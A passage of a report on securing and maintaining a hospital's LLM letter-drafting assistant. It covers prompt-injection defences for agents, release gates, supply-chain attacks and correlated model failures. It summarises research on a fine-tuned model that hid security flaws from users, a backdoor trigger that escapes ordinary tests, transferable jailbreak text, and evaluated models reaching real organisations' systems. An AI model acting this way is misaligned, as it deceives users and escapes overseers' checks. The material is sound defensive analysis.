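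Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to groups of agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These results are a poor measure of the gap between the two defences, because most of the benchmark's attacks did not target it. When the researchers designed an attack that did, it succeeded against agents that were each protected by CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models.

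### Advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand recommend a simpler limit, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), also advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, it suggests considering other solutions, including dropping tasks of little value.

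This advice doesn't depend on anyone writing correct labels and policies, and it also limits the harm from a model's ordinary mistakes, which CaMeL and FIDES don't prevent. But many organisations already use agents for more than it recommends. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that better designs allow wider use. They say tests usually compare protected and unprotected agents that both work unsupervised, although in practice many unprotected agents must ask a person before any important action. An agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when it can't show that an action complies with its policies. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES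 by telling the planner about the policies so that it can choose steps that comply. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals.

Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but a user who only skims the email could authorise ten harmful actions. Kolluri and colleagues ran their tests without attacks and assumed a person would approve whatever was needed to complete a task. Their results therefore measure how many questions the agent asks, not how well people answer them.

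Both sides reject an agent with broad access and an open-ended job. They disagree about narrow agents that handle sensitive data, such as the hospital's assistant. A strict reading of the agencies' advice would rule out the assistant because patient records are sensitive. However, the agencies describe agents as systems that pursue loosely specified goals, act on their own and make long-term plans. Little of that description applies to the assistant if an engineer writes the four-line program and the model only drafts text.

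The hospital can decide by assuming that an attacker controls every untrusted value and working out the worst that each tool call could then do. For the drafting assistant, the worst result is a letter that is false or reveals too much, and a specialist who doesn't notice the problem. The hospital might accept that risk if its checks show that specialists read the drafts. If an agent instead updated patients' medicine lists from incoming letters, each letter would have to determine the change, so separating the planner from the reader couldn't distinguish an honest update from a dangerous one. The hospital should then follow the agencies' advice and leave the decision to a pharmacist or doctor.

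## Keeping a system secure as its parts change

The record for the hospital group's letter-drafting model is valid until 1 November 2027, or until someone changes the weights, instructions, filter or tools. One of these will probably change well before that date. The group therefore needs to know which tests to repeat after each change, and it needs someone who can stop a change that fails them.

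### A release gate

A release gate is a checkpoint where a named person decides whether a new version may go live. At the hospital group, the programmers would bring these items to the gate:

- test results, with the hash or version number of every part tested
- the bill of materials, with differences from the running version marked
- all open deviations from the architecture, with their owners and expiry dates
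- a description of the change and the threats it affects
- instructions for reversing the release, with the date someone last tried them.

Software can do part of the checking. It can compare the hashes in the test results with those of the files waiting for release, which catches small fixes made after testing. It can also block a release if a deviation has expired or the bill of materials contains an unexplained package.

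A person has to judge the rest. This could be the head of the group's central security team, but it shouldn't be the project manager, who would miss a deadline by refusing. The group could also require a senior doctor's agreement when the wording of the drafts will change. Whoever accepts a version that failed a test should record the failure as a new deviation with an owner and an expiry date. ETSI's baseline recommends new security tests after a major update but doesn't require them, so the group has to make them compulsory itself.

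The group can reverse a release only if it keeps the whole previous version, including its weights, instructions, filter, tool settings and search index. The group could also start with one hospital and wait a week before updating the other five.

Going back to the old version doesn't recall letters that specialists have already approved and sent, and any notes the faulty version saved in the assistant's memory remain until someone deletes them. If the new version fixed a security flaw, going back also brings back the flaw. The group might then have to switch the assistant off and let specialists write their own replies until a working fix is ready.

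### Which tests to repeat

Revalidation means repeating some or all of a component's tests after it changes. A reasonable rule is to repeat every test whose result could depend on the changed part. Automated tests, such as asking the record gateway for a second patient's record, cost almost nothing, so the group can run them at every release. The table covers the more expensive tests.

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
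|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a compressed copy | Any behaviour could differ | Hash and signature check, sample tests with new letters, specialists' search for failures, accuracy of drafts, test of the complete system |
| Fine-tuning | The model could lose safeguards unrelated to the new training | Everything for new weights, a check of the training data, and questions that have nothing to do with letters |
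| Changed system prompt (the standing instructions) | The model could follow instructions in letters more readily | Sample tests, all letters that misled earlier versions, a short search by one specialist, accuracy of drafts |
| New tool | Patient data could have a new way out | The tool's permissions, every route from patient records to an outside address, specialists' search with the tool connected |
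| New data source | Strangers could write text that the model reads | Hidden instructions planted in the source, access rules for each type of user, accuracy of drafts |
| Supplier's update to a hosted model | Any behaviour could differ, and the hospital has no files to check | Everything for new weights except the hash and signature check |

The group can test a supplier's update before release only if it knows the update is coming. It should ask for a model with a fixed version name, advance notice of changes and a period when both versions are available. Some suppliers also offer a name that always points to their latest model. A hospital that uses such a name could get new weights overnight before anyone there has tested or approved them.

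Regularly testing the model on a sample of letters gives some protection against unannounced changes. Suppose an update raises the share of test letters that mislead the model from almost zero to 1%. A nightly run of 50 letters has about a 40% chance of catching at least one failure on the first night. After six nights with different letters, the chance rises to 95%. The hospital would probably notice within a week, but the model would have been drafting real replies in the meantime.

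### Fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour

The extra tests for fine-tuning are useful even if a hospital only wants to teach the model its house style. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on one narrow task can affect how a model behaves outside that task.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it didn't mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for, and another model graded the answers. On the eight questions in the main test, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned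 model's rate was about 6%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Training on the same insecure code did not have the effect either when the user in the examples requested it for a security class. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant that deceives its user.

The fine-tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a tester who checked only refusals could have passed it. In another experiment, the researchers added a trigger to the training examples that contained insecure code. The model then gave bad answers about half the time when the trigger was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't, so ordinary test questions would almost certainly not have revealed the problem.

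A hospital's past replies resemble the secure code much more than the insecure code, so these figures don't predict what would happen to its model. But the Princeton researchers who weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023 also found a smaller loss of safety after training on ordinary, harmless data. The hospital should run the same questions before and after fine-tuning and compare the results. It should also check who could have added examples to the training set.

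### Certified or repaired software

Repeating tests takes time, and a security fix may be too urgent to wait. Cryptographic modules have had this problem for years, because each certificate covers a fixed version.

Suppose a cloud company runs the letter-drafting model for a US federal hospital and encrypts the letters with a validated module. Researchers publish a serious flaw in that module, and its maker releases a patch the same day. The patched version fixes the flaw but has not yet been validated. Vaughan (2024), in *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53*, quotes NIST's strict position that unvalidated cryptography gives federal data no protection, as if the data were "unprotected plaintext". Under that rule, letters encrypted with the patched module formally count as unencrypted.

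NIST nevertheless says it is generally best to install a patch for a known risk quickly and then put the new version through an expedited validation. It leaves the decision to each organisation, because the validation programme has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

The length of the gap depends on the validation queue. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported early in the year that the latest 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days. The backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, even though the NIST laboratory that includes the programme had lost about 89 staff in a year. Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, reported in October that the programme aimed to have no queue by mid-2026.

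It has come fairly close for new arrivals. On 26 November 2026, NIST listed only 13 modules as waiting for a review to begin, and nine of them had entered that stage within the past month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025.

The wait for a review has shortened, but the review itself still takes months, as the encryption module for the programming language Go shows. According to sec-certs, the first version waited at least 200 days for a review and left the list after 344. The next version joined the list in April 2026 and waited about 80 days. Reviewers and the laboratory began exchanging comments in August and were still doing so in mid-November. When Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced the certificate for version 1.0.0, the current Go release already included version 1.26.0, so users who insisted on a certificate had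 to stay with the older module.

These times are for full validations. NIST has a faster route that can be used for patches to published flaws, but its advice gives no typical duration for that route. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues describe a project to shorten reviews by having laboratories submit test evidence in a structured form that software can process.

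### FedRAMP's policy on patched modules

FedRAMP, the US programme that reviews cloud services for federal agencies, has settled the conflict mostly in favour of patching. FedRAMP (2025) distinguishes update streams, which contain the latest fixes whether or not they have been validated, from validated module streams, which contain only validated versions. A cloud company must choose one as its default and explain the choice in its security plan. FedRAMP encourages update streams because known flaws can create risks that outweigh the value of a certificate.

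When someone finds a flaw, the company must check whether a newer version removes it. If so, it must update promptly where feasible, even if the newer version has no certificate. If it can't update, it must write a plan to fix the flaw or reduce the risk. A company on an update stream must also keep evidence that each new major version went to the validation programme within six months of release. Agencies can see which versions are in use.

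The preference for patching has exceptions. If another control already blocks an attack on the flaw, the validated version may be safer than the patched one, whose new code could contain mistakes that validation would reveal. FedRAMP also wants companies to consider how much of the tested code has changed, and strongly prefers modules whose encryption algorithms have passed NIST's separate automated tests, which a maker can run for every release.

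Bouncy Castle (2025), which supplies validated modules for Java and C#, responded by starting an update stream. It told customers they could install patches without losing compliance as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same. FedRAMP has a broader policy and generally prefers the update even when the tested functions have changed.

New rules are replacing this policy. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) sets different duties for four classes of certification:

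| Class | Use of validated modules or their update streams |
|---|---|
| A and B | Allowed, not required |
| C | Recommended |
| D | Required |

Even in class D, a company can install a patch immediately if the module it came from has an active validation. But a note added in October 2026 excludes new algorithms in an update, because nobody has validated them in any version. This could matter as makers add encryption designed to resist quantum computers, because an update could combine an urgent repair with a new algorithm that the rules don't cover.

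Companies could adopt the rules from July 2026. Those with existing certifications must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June for services on the older certification route. The three rules on cryptographic modules do not repeat the six-month deadline for submitting major versions, so makers are under less pressure to return for validation.

A hospital could use a similar policy for the ordinary software around its model. If the record gateway has a serious flaw, the head of security could approve the patch after the automated tests and set a date for the remaining tests. Doing this with the model's weights would be riskier. Automated tests can quickly show that a patch hasn't broken an encryption algorithm, but retraining a model to resist one attack may change its answers to any letter. Unless the attack is already under way, the hospital would do better to tighten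 a control outside the model first and test the new weights before using them.

### Approving changes in advance

Some changes are predictable. A supplier often knows that it will retrain a model every few months, even if it doesn't know what the new weights will be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get approval for such changes in advance.

A significant change to a medical device already on sale generally needs another submission to the FDA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A 2022 law authorised an alternative, a predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol explains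 how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

Skin-lesion software is one of the FDA's example scenarios. An invented plan for a program that helps dermatologists find melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, might contain these entries:

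| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model on new photographs to reduce false alarms |
| Protocol: data management | Use photographs from at least five clinics, each with a laboratory diagnosis; keep test patients out of the training data |
| Protocol: retraining | Adjust the weights but keep the model's structure and its inputs |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | Find at least 95% of melanomas in 1,000 new cases and in each skin-tone group, with fewer false alarms than the current version |
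| Protocol: update procedures | Tell clinics what has changed, monitor results for three months and keep the previous version ready |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could improve the average but harm one group of patients; the separate results for each group would reveal this |

If the retrained model finds 96% of melanomas and passes the other tests, the maker can release it without another submission. If it finds 94%, the maker can't release it under the plan or lower the pass mark afterwards. The plan also wouldn't cover a version for patients to use at home, because the FDA approved tests for software that dermatologists use.

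Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised the August 2025 edition of the guidance, note that a plan covers only the changes it specifies and that other changes can still require a new submission. A plan also can't include a fix for a flaw that nobody has found. For many medical devices, however, FDA guidance from 2017 says that a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, usually needs no new submission.

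Few makers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues. They found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices they identified as authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The low share partly reflects timing, since the FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024. Dabek and colleagues called the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity, but their figures don't show whether devices with plans improved faster or worked better.

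The hospital group could write a similar plan for its release gate. The plan might allow a new release of the same model to go live if none of 3,000 new letters misleads it, two specialists complete another search, and its drafts are at least as accurate as before. The accuracy requirement alone, like the one in the skin-lesion example, wouldn't reveal whether the model had become easier to attack. Writing down the pass marks before the results arrive would make it harder for a team under pressure to explain away a failure.

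### Retiring a system

When the hospital group stops using the assistant, it should revoke the assistant's keys and accounts before deleting its data, because deleting data from every backup may take weeks, and during that time a forgotten key could still open the patient records. The group would close the assistant's accounts on the record gateway and mail service, cancel its key for the model supplier and remove its firewall rules. An engineer should then try each old key to confirm that it no longer works.

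The next task is to find all the data. Besides the original letters, the group may have extracted text, drafts, logs, a search index, test sets and copies on the supplier's servers. If the hospital fine-tuned the model on old letters, the new weights also count as a copy, since a model can memorise parts of its training data. No method reliably removes one patient's details from trained weights without retraining, so the hospital should delete the fine-tuned weights, including compressed versions. An accurate bill of materials makes these copies easier to find. If encrypted backups are difficult to erase, the hospital can destroy the only key.

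The group has to keep some records. The law may require hospitals to keep the letters they sent, and investigators may later need to know which version of the assistant drafted a particular letter. The group can keep the approvals, version numbers, hashes and test results without keeping a working assistant or its full logs.

A supplier can also withdraw a model that the hospital still wants. On 5 January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 from general availability on its developer platform. It had notified developers on 30 June 2025, which gave them 189 days to move to another model. The replacement would count as new weights for the hospital, and the standing instructions would probably need changes too, because staff had adjusted them to the old model.

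A notice period of 189 days should give the hospital enough time for its own tests if it starts promptly. However, validating a cryptographic module recently took 348 days on average. If models needed certificates that took as long, a customer who applied on the day of the notice would lose the old model about five months before the new one was certified. The hospital can reduce this risk by testing a second supplier's model in advance and repeating the tests whenever that model changes. If the hospital runs downloaded weights on its own servers, the supplier usually can't switch them off, but may stop publishing fixes and warnings about them.

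## When many systems share the same flaw

When many systems share a part, one flaw in it can make them all fail together, which is called a common-mode failure. Reference architectures and validated components encourage organisations to share parts, so a flaw that testers miss can affect far more systems than a mistake in one organisation's custom code.

### The argument against uniformity

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known version of this argument about Microsoft Windows, which then ran on the great majority of personal computers. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, could spread with little information about its next target because nearly all computers had the same flaws. The paper called the result a cascade failure.

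Geer and colleagues argued that a spare computer protects against random faults, such as a broken disk, but not against attacks, because one that takes over a computer will also take over an identical spare. Only a different kind of system would survive. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government, with common standards so that different systems could still work together.

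A trade group that had long campaigned against Microsoft published the report, which mixed this argument with an attack on the company. Geer and colleagues also estimated that Microsoft's operating systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones, based on the amount of code rather than a count of flaws. The technology writer Jon Udell, in *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003), agreed that the uniformity was a national security risk but found the report "strangely unsatisfactory".

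Another reply is that computers can differ without coming from different suppliers. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports Microsoft's March 2006 announcement that Windows Vista would include "code-scrambling diversity". Each computer would place parts of its software at different memory addresses, so an attack written for one layout would usually fail on another. Geer felt vindicated, but the change also weakened the case for his 50% limit because it made identical products harder to attack in bulk. The computer scientists Fred Schneider and Ken Birman argued in 2009 that combining a uniform system with this kind of automatic variation is a sensible defence.

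Diversity also costs money, because an organisation with two operating systems has to patch both and train staff on both. An attacker who only wants a way in can also use a flaw in either. The benefit goes mainly to the sector as a whole, which is less likely to lose all its systems at once.

### A sector of 1,000 systems

Geer and colleagues believed that the shared product was also the more flawed one. The choice is harder if the shared component is better than what most organisations could build themselves, as a validated component should be. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 organisations each build a custom system with an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. Alternatively, they could all use one component with a 1% chance of a serious flaw.

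| | 1,000 custom systems | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for each organisation | 5% | 1% |
| Expected number of flawed systems | 50 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 7 | About 99 |
| Likely outcome | Between 36 and 64 flawed systems | No flawed systems |
| Chance that all 1,000 are flawed | Practically zero | 1% |

For the custom systems, the number of flawed systems has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. If the systems all use the shared component, either none of the 1,000 is flawed or all of them are.

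A single organisation is better off with the shared component, which cuts its risk by four-fifths. A regulator who simply adds up the damage would also prefer it, since ten expected failures are better than 50. But failures can do more harm when they happen together. If 50 hospitals lose a system, their neighbours can take some of their patients, which is impossible if all 1,000 lose it. With these percentages, custom systems are better for the sector only if each failure in a general collapse does more than five times the harm of an isolated one.

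The 50% limit would make it less likely that every system is flawed, but it would not change the expected number of flawed systems. If half of the sector's 1,000 systems used one component and half used another, each component with an independent 1% risk of a flaw, the expected number would still be ten. The chance that all 1,000 were flawed would fall from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that exactly 500 were flawed would be about 2%.

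A flaw in the shared component is easier to repair, because one patch can fix every system whose owner installs it. Someone has to find and fix each of the 50 custom flaws separately, and some owners will never look. But an attacker who finds one flaw in the shared component has 1,000 possible victims.

The calculation for custom systems assumes that their flaws are independent. If all 1,000 builders used the same programming library, with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the sector would face the 1% risk of total failure on top of its 50 separate flaws. This is a realistic concern for AI, where even a custom system can depend on thousands of packages its builders didn't write.

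### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Teams that write all their own code can still make the same mistakes as one another. This matters for N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

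*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that shared tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

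The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Given the programs' individual failure rates, about 126 cases would have had two or more failures if the failures had been independent.

Programs from both universities had the same faults. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Similarly, hospitals that write their own record gateways could all overlook patients who have two record numbers.

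The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed the work. The original paper concludes that separate versions may still improve reliability, but by less than the independence assumption predicts. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same case. The 1,000 custom systems would probably have more failures in common than the calculation assumes, but still far fewer than systems that share an identical component.

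N-version programming stayed rare because it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But if language models write all the versions, any gain in reliability depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

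Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and then had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions. On the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
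|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HELM, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so an organisation that picks the two most accurate models may get less diversity than one that picks two less accurate ones.

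Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, a user who checks one model's answers against another's will miss the mistakes they share. On HELM, this check would have missed 60% of the cases where both models were wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen applicants independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so errors may not explain the whole difference.

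*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Three forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had different reasons for that answer.

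None of these experiments tested attacks, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere did in 2023. They built texts that made freely available models ignore their safety training. The same texts worked on several commercial models, though success rates varied widely. A letter that misleads one supplier's model may therefore mislead another's. The hospital can check this by testing any second model it considers with the three letters that misled its current one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends measuring how models behave, because counting suppliers or model families may overstate how diverse the models are.

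### ShadowMQ

Competing products for running AI models can also share flaws. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells protection against such flaws, examined Meta's Llama Stack. The software received messages from other programs through the ZeroMQ library and unpacked them with pickle, a format that can run commands when a program loads it. It didn't check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the connection could take over the server.

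Oligo then found nearly identical code in other companies' products. Programmers had copied it from one project to the next, sometimes line for line. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, competes with vLLM, yet its vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ, and The Hacker News (2025) reported on it that November.

| Project | Repair, according to Oligo |
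|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024 |
| vLLM | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete when Oligo published its account |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research) | None when Oligo published its account |

The first and last complete fixes were eight months apart. Oligo doesn't say when the original mistake was made, so its account doesn't establish how long the flaw went unnoticed. It is also unclear how many systems the flaw affected. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to AI servers in real use, but other kinds of software use ZeroMQ too. Oligo demonstrated attacks on two of the products and described no actual victims.

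Copied code combines the disadvantages of shared and custom software. The projects had the same flaw, as users of a shared library would, but each had its own copy of the code and needed its own patch. Meta's patch did not fix vLLM. A bill of materials might not have revealed the connection, since it would normally list SGLang as a package but not show that one of its files came from elsewhere. An organisation that ran both vLLM and SGLang for safety would have had the same flaw in both.

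### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many suppliers through one interface. Users install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions that stole passwords and access keys from the computers where they were installed.

LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, without specifying a fixed version (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). LiteLLM's two executives believe that a compromised copy of Trivy ran in the same environment as the passwords for publishing new releases and gave the attackers access to them.

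PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives these figures for the attack:

- Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Automated systems often download a package repeatedly, so the number of affected organisations was probably much smaller.
- The first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes.
- PyPI blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more likely to be right, because PyPI received the reports and blocked the package.

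The attack was detected partly by luck. According to Trend Micro (2026), a security company, a mistake in the malicious code made it start endless copies of itself and crash the computer. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer. In *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), FutureSearch says it was the first to report the attack to PyPI.

LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March, six days after the attack. Installing it did not stop the attackers from using the stolen keys, so LiteLLM also told users to replace every password and key on affected computers.

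PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Users who had locked their installation to an earlier version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software with its components locked to specific versions.

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system and began signing its container images. But on 21 October, its release system built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0, which also stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM (2026) said the incident was contained by 20:30 UTC that day and published its analysis of the cause two days later. This time the attackers also compromised the container images, which would have passed a signature check because LiteLLM's own system had signed them.

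### Misconfigured test environments

Testing services can also be shared components. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let their models reach the systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed three such breaches. According to the companies, one outside evaluator ran several of these environments.

An independent evaluator can find problems that a developer misses. But if many developers hire the same evaluator, a single error in its setup can affect all their tests. Developers can reduce this risk by confirming for themselves, before each test, that the environment has no route to the outside.

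### Four ways to limit the damage

A second supplier helps most when the first one withdraws a model or has an outage, and protects less well against malicious letters. Suppose that 1% of malicious letters mislead the hospital's model, and the hospital accepts a draft only if a second, equally resistant model agrees with it. If the models failed independently, 0.01% of the letters would mislead both, a hundredfold reduction in risk. If half the letters that mislead one model also mislead the other, the figure is 0.5%, so the second model only halves the risk.

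The hospital should also check the software that connects it to the two suppliers. Many organisations use LiteLLM because it makes switching between models easy, but a malicious version could steal the keys for both suppliers.

Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a flaw, even when every organisation has it. With ShadowMQ, the hospital could accept messages only from its own servers and require each sender to prove its identity. A firewall that blocks every unlisted address would have stopped March's malicious LiteLLM versions from sending stolen keys to the attackers' website. That protection has to cover the computers that build and test the software, which often have wider internet access than those in daily use. The isolating software also needs patches, since many organisations may use the same firewall and share its flaws.

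Staged updates protect against bad new releases. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore versions published in the last three days, for example. This would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions published in March, which PyPI blocked within three hours. PyPI also recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, so that nothing new is installed without a deliberate change.

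Delaying updates also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. The Slammer worm spread through Microsoft software in 2003, six months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. To reduce this risk, PyPI advises users to combine a cooldown with a scanner that identifies urgent security fixes, and some update tools automatically skip the delay for those fixes. LiteLLM warns that attackers can now use AI agents to work out from a public patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes. It plans to give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them. A cooldown also doesn't protect against a flaw like ShadowMQ, which was already in the software people were using.

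A fallback is a way to keep working with the component switched off. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that each ran two programs and compared their results. If the programs for the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310 disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On part of the Swedish railway network, a disagreement turned the signals red. Neither system needed a way to tell which program was right. The hospital could similarly send a letter to a specialist whenever its two models disagree, although this would miss letters that mislead both models.

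The hospital's simplest fallback is to have specialists write all the replies, which it needs to test with real work. Suppose it switches the assistant off for a day and finds that its specialists can answer 120 of the 200 letters that arrive. The backlog would grow by 80 letters a day, reaching 400 after five working days, so the hospital would need a rule for which patients come first. Borrowing staff from the other five hospitals would work if only one assistant failed, but not if all six used the same flawed component, because every hospital would then need its own staff.

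## Choosing between standard and custom designs

Six separately designed assistants would be less likely to fail on the same day than six copies of one design, but the hospital group would have to pay for six designs and six security reviews. The group would also have to consider which design each hospital could keep secure for years.

The best argument for a standard design is that expertise is scarce. Few people understand both hospital records software and attacks on language models, and six hospitals together can afford more of their time than one can. A standard design is also easier to audit. An auditor who has examined the assistant at one hospital knows where to find the gateway and the logs at the next, and can repeat the tests and compare the results. When someone finds a flaw, the group can write and test one patch and install it at all six.

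A custom design can fit a hospital that differs from the others. One hospital might receive handwritten letters in two languages, use records software from the 1990s or be subject to a law against sending patient data abroad. A standard design built for typed letters, modern software and a model on foreign servers would need so many changes to work there that its earlier test results would no longer apply.

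A custom design can also omit functions that the hospital doesn't need. A supplier with many customers includes functions for all of them, such as reading images or opening web pages, and each one could give an attacker another way in. Customers can often switch these functions off, but the code stays on the server and an update might switch them back on. A hospital that owns its design can also change it without waiting for a supplier, and no supplier can raise the price.

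Standard designs are easiest to justify when the sites are alike. A custom design makes sense only if the owner can keep enough skilled staff. If only one programmer understands a hospital's custom gateway, the hospital depends on that programmer instead of a supplier.

### The cost for six hospitals

Take the record gateway as an example, with invented figures in any currency. A shared validation costs *F* = 600,000. Adapting the validated gateway to one hospital and checking the result costs *a* = 50,000. Reviewing a custom gateway costs *b* = 150,000. For *n* hospitals, the totals are:

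shared route = *F* + *na*

custom route = *nb*

Sharing is cheaper when *nb* is greater than *F* + *na*, or when *n* exceeds *F*/(*b* − *a*). Here that threshold is 600,000/100,000, or six. The group has six hospitals, so either route would cost 900,000. With a seventh hospital, sharing would save 100,000.

Shared and custom designs can cost the same but differ in security. The shared design gets one review, with four times the budget of each custom review. The custom designs get six smaller reviews, and each team of reviewers has to start with unfamiliar code.

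Someone also has to pay the 600,000 for validation up front. A single hospital would not commission it alone, because it would spend 650,000 to avoid a review that costs 150,000. A hospital group can share the cost, and a supplier can recover it by selling to many customers. If 60 hospitals bought the gateway, each one's share of the validation would be 10,000.

The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change. Each row below starts from the original figures.

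| Change | Calculation | Break-even number of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit raises the cost of adaptation to 90,000 per hospital | 600,000/(150,000 − 90,000) | 10 |
| The supplier charges each hospital an extra 10,000 a year for five years | 600,000/(150,000 − 100,000) | 12 |
| The supplier charges an extra 20,000 a year for five years | The two costs per hospital are equal | None; sharing never pays |
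| A serious flaw costs a hospital 1 million, with a 5% chance for custom gateways and 1% for the shared one | 600,000/(200,000 − 60,000) | 4.3, so sharing pays from five |
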